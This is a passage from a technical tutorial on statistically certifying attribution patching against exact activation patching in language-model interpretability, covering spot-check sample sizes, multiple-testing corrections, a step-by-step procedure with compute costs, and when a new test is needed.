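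A high agreement rate also gives almost no information about missed components. If attribution patching were wrong about 39 components on every prompt and right about all the others, its agreement rate in the remainder would be 99.9%. This test suits someone who reports effect sizes, but it can't replace the spot-checks.

The analyst could put the spot-checks into a confidence sequence by scoring a component 1 if it is important. With bets limited to one half, ruling out 39 missed components would take about 6,100 clean checks, twice as many as the fixed plan requires. The fixed plan already allows early rejection, so there is little reason to do this.

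### Testing many tasks at once

If an analyst certifies attribution patching on ten tasks, each with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten results are correct can be much lower. It is about 60% if the tests are independent, because $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If the tests are related, it could be higher or lower than 60%, but it can't fall below 50%.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of statements, so each one needs 99.5% confidence. With 3,000 clean checks per task, the limit on missed components would rise from 38 to 67. Keeping it at 38 would take about 5,060 checks per task.

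The correction isn't necessary if the analyst claims only that the method is good enough on every task, and only when all ten tests succeed. If the method isn't good enough on some task, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that task's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all ten. But a good method will often fail at least one test. A method that missed just two components on each task would pass all ten only 21% of the time.

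Choosing among methods requires a correction. An analyst who tests attribution patching and nine variants on one task, then reports whichever passed, has had ten chances to get a pass by luck. Asiaee recommends either correcting the intervals or stating that the analyst chose the result after seeing it.

Ten successes are also limited evidence that the method will work on an eleventh task. Even if the ten tasks were a random sample from a large family and every test gave the right answer, the method could fail on up to 26% of the family at 95% confidence.

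### The complete procedure

This plan is for the running example, where the analyst wants a shortlist for exact patching. They choose the standards in the first step and don't change them afterwards.

1. **Write the claim.** State the components, prompts, corruption, direction, metric and threshold for importance, here 0.10 logits. Choose the list length, the acceptable number of missed components, the confidence level and the number of attempts.
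2. **Measure the numerical error.** Patch 200 components on 20 pairs at two batch sizes. If the results differ by more than a small fraction of the threshold, use higher precision.
3. **Run attribution patching** on all 500 pairs and save every score.
4. **Run a pilot** on 100 random components. Use it to choose the number of pairs per spot-check, and investigate any large errors with a freeze test. Don't count these components as spot-checks.
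5. **Spot-check 3,000 fresh random components** on 20 pairs each, and follow up the ones with larger averages on all 500. Doing this before verifying the list avoids wasted work if the method fails.
6. **Verify the top 200** by exact patching.
7. **Test random groups** from the remainder, and repeat some runs with smaller groups to see whether effects add up.
8. **Try a new template** to see whether the important components stay important.
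9. **Decide, and publish the claim with its interval,** including failed attempts and any adaptive sampling.

| Work | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2,000 | 2 minutes |
| Numerical error | 8,000 | 7 minutes |
| Pilot | 2,000 | 2 minutes |
| Spot-checks with follow-up | 88,800 | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| Verified list | 100,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Random groups | 120,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
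| New template | 3,000 | 3 minutes |
| Total | 323,800 | 4.5 hours |

The fairest comparison is with screening the whole remainder on 20 pairs, with follow-up, which would take about 16 hours and leave very little to certify. For a single task on a model this small, an analyst with enough time might reasonably do that instead. The procedure is more useful for models with more components, because the number of spot-checks needed to establish a given upper limit on the share of important components hardly changes as the model grows, although a given limit on their number does require more spot-checks.

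The number of hits among the 3,000 spot-checks determines the outcome:

- **No hits: use the method.** At 95% confidence, at most 39 important components are missing from the list. The group test should also have found nothing large.
- **One to three hits: use it with a correction, if a correction works.** Look for a shared cause and apply a repair aimed at it, such as the QK fix for saturated attention, or verify a longer list. Then draw a fresh sample. A common shift won't help.
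- **Four or more hits: reject the method** for this task and set of components. Use exact patching, divide the network more coarsely, or test a different approximation from the beginning.

Drawing the line between three and four hits is a judgement, but the error rates are reasonable. A method that missed 100 components would get four or more hits about 94% of the time, while one that missed 10 would do so less than 1% of the time. If the plan allows a second attempt after a correction, each attempt should use 97.5% confidence, which raises the upper limit on missed components after a check with no hits from 39 to 49. A method that fails its second attempt is also rejected.

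Someone who wants to report effect sizes would use the tolerance test instead of the spot-checks. If the lower limit of the agreement rate passed the target, they would use the scores as they are. If the original scores failed but corrected scores passed on a fresh sample, they would use the corrected scores. Otherwise, they would report only exact effects.

### When the checks disagree

**If the correlation is high but a spot-check finds a missed component**, the spot-check matters more for a search, because one badly ranked component hardly affects a correlation. The high correlation may still justify using the scores to describe typical components.

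**The correlation is low, but the spot-checks find no problems.** The disagreement may be confined to tiny effects whose order is random because of rounding error. If repeated exact measurements also correlate poorly with each other, the low correlation isn't evidence against attribution patching. The analyst can use the shortlist but shouldn't publish a ranking of the whole model.

If the spot-checks reveal no problems but one component stands out in the group test, the analyst should patch that component alone. If its exact effect is large, attribution patching missed it and the random sample did not include it, so it belongs on the list. If the effect is small, the component probably matters only in combination with others.

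The group test rules out effects above 0.094, but a spot-check finds one of 0.15. The spot-check measures the effect exactly, so the bound is wrong. The bound could have failed by chance, which the test allows 5% of the time, but non-additive effects are a more likely explanation, so the analyst should discard the bound.

If top-k recall is low but the selected components capture most of the total effect, several components near the cut-off probably have almost equal effects. A longer shortlist solves this. A published ranking should show these components as tied.

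### Changes that require a new test

A new model needs a new test, even if it belongs to the same family as one already tested. Other changes can matter as much as a change of model, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives some idea of how large their effects can be.

The error varies with the type of component. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the residual stream; in GPT-2 small, it was 5.1% and 42.1%. Combinations of components need a separate test, because even perfect scores for single components wouldn't validate a search for combinations. When Xu and colleagues added up the exact effects of single expert replacements to predict which combinations had the largest effects, they found only 69% of the top five on Qwen3.6 and 77% on Gemma4.

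Attribution patching's error can vary by task. For the five most important heads in Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 7% on the greater-than task, 17% on names and 52% on facts.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, the median error was 4.9% when the replacement activations came from other prompts and 13.2% when they were zeros. In Pythia-410M, zeros gave the smaller error, at 9.4% compared with 13.3% for other prompts. An analyst therefore can't assume that a corruption that gave a small error on one model will do so on the next.

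The choice of metric made less difference in the one direct comparison, on 128 neurons in Pythia-410M's last layer. The median error was 33% for the raw logit, 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the log probability, with overlapping intervals. These metrics are closely related, though, and a metric such as the error in a robot's movement might behave very differently.

**Numerical precision** also belongs on the list, because the gains from Xu and colleagues' predictor were smaller in earlier 16-bit measurements than in the main 32-bit ones.

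New prompts from the same templates don't require a new test if the certificate already covers that wider population. After a seemingly minor change, such as a small software update, the analyst can patch the 60 known important components and 500 random ones on 20 pairs each, which takes about nine minutes. If the result is bad, the old certificate no longer applies. A good result is evidence against a large deterioration, but 500 clean checks could still miss more than 200 important components, so the analyst shouldn't present this result as a new certificate.
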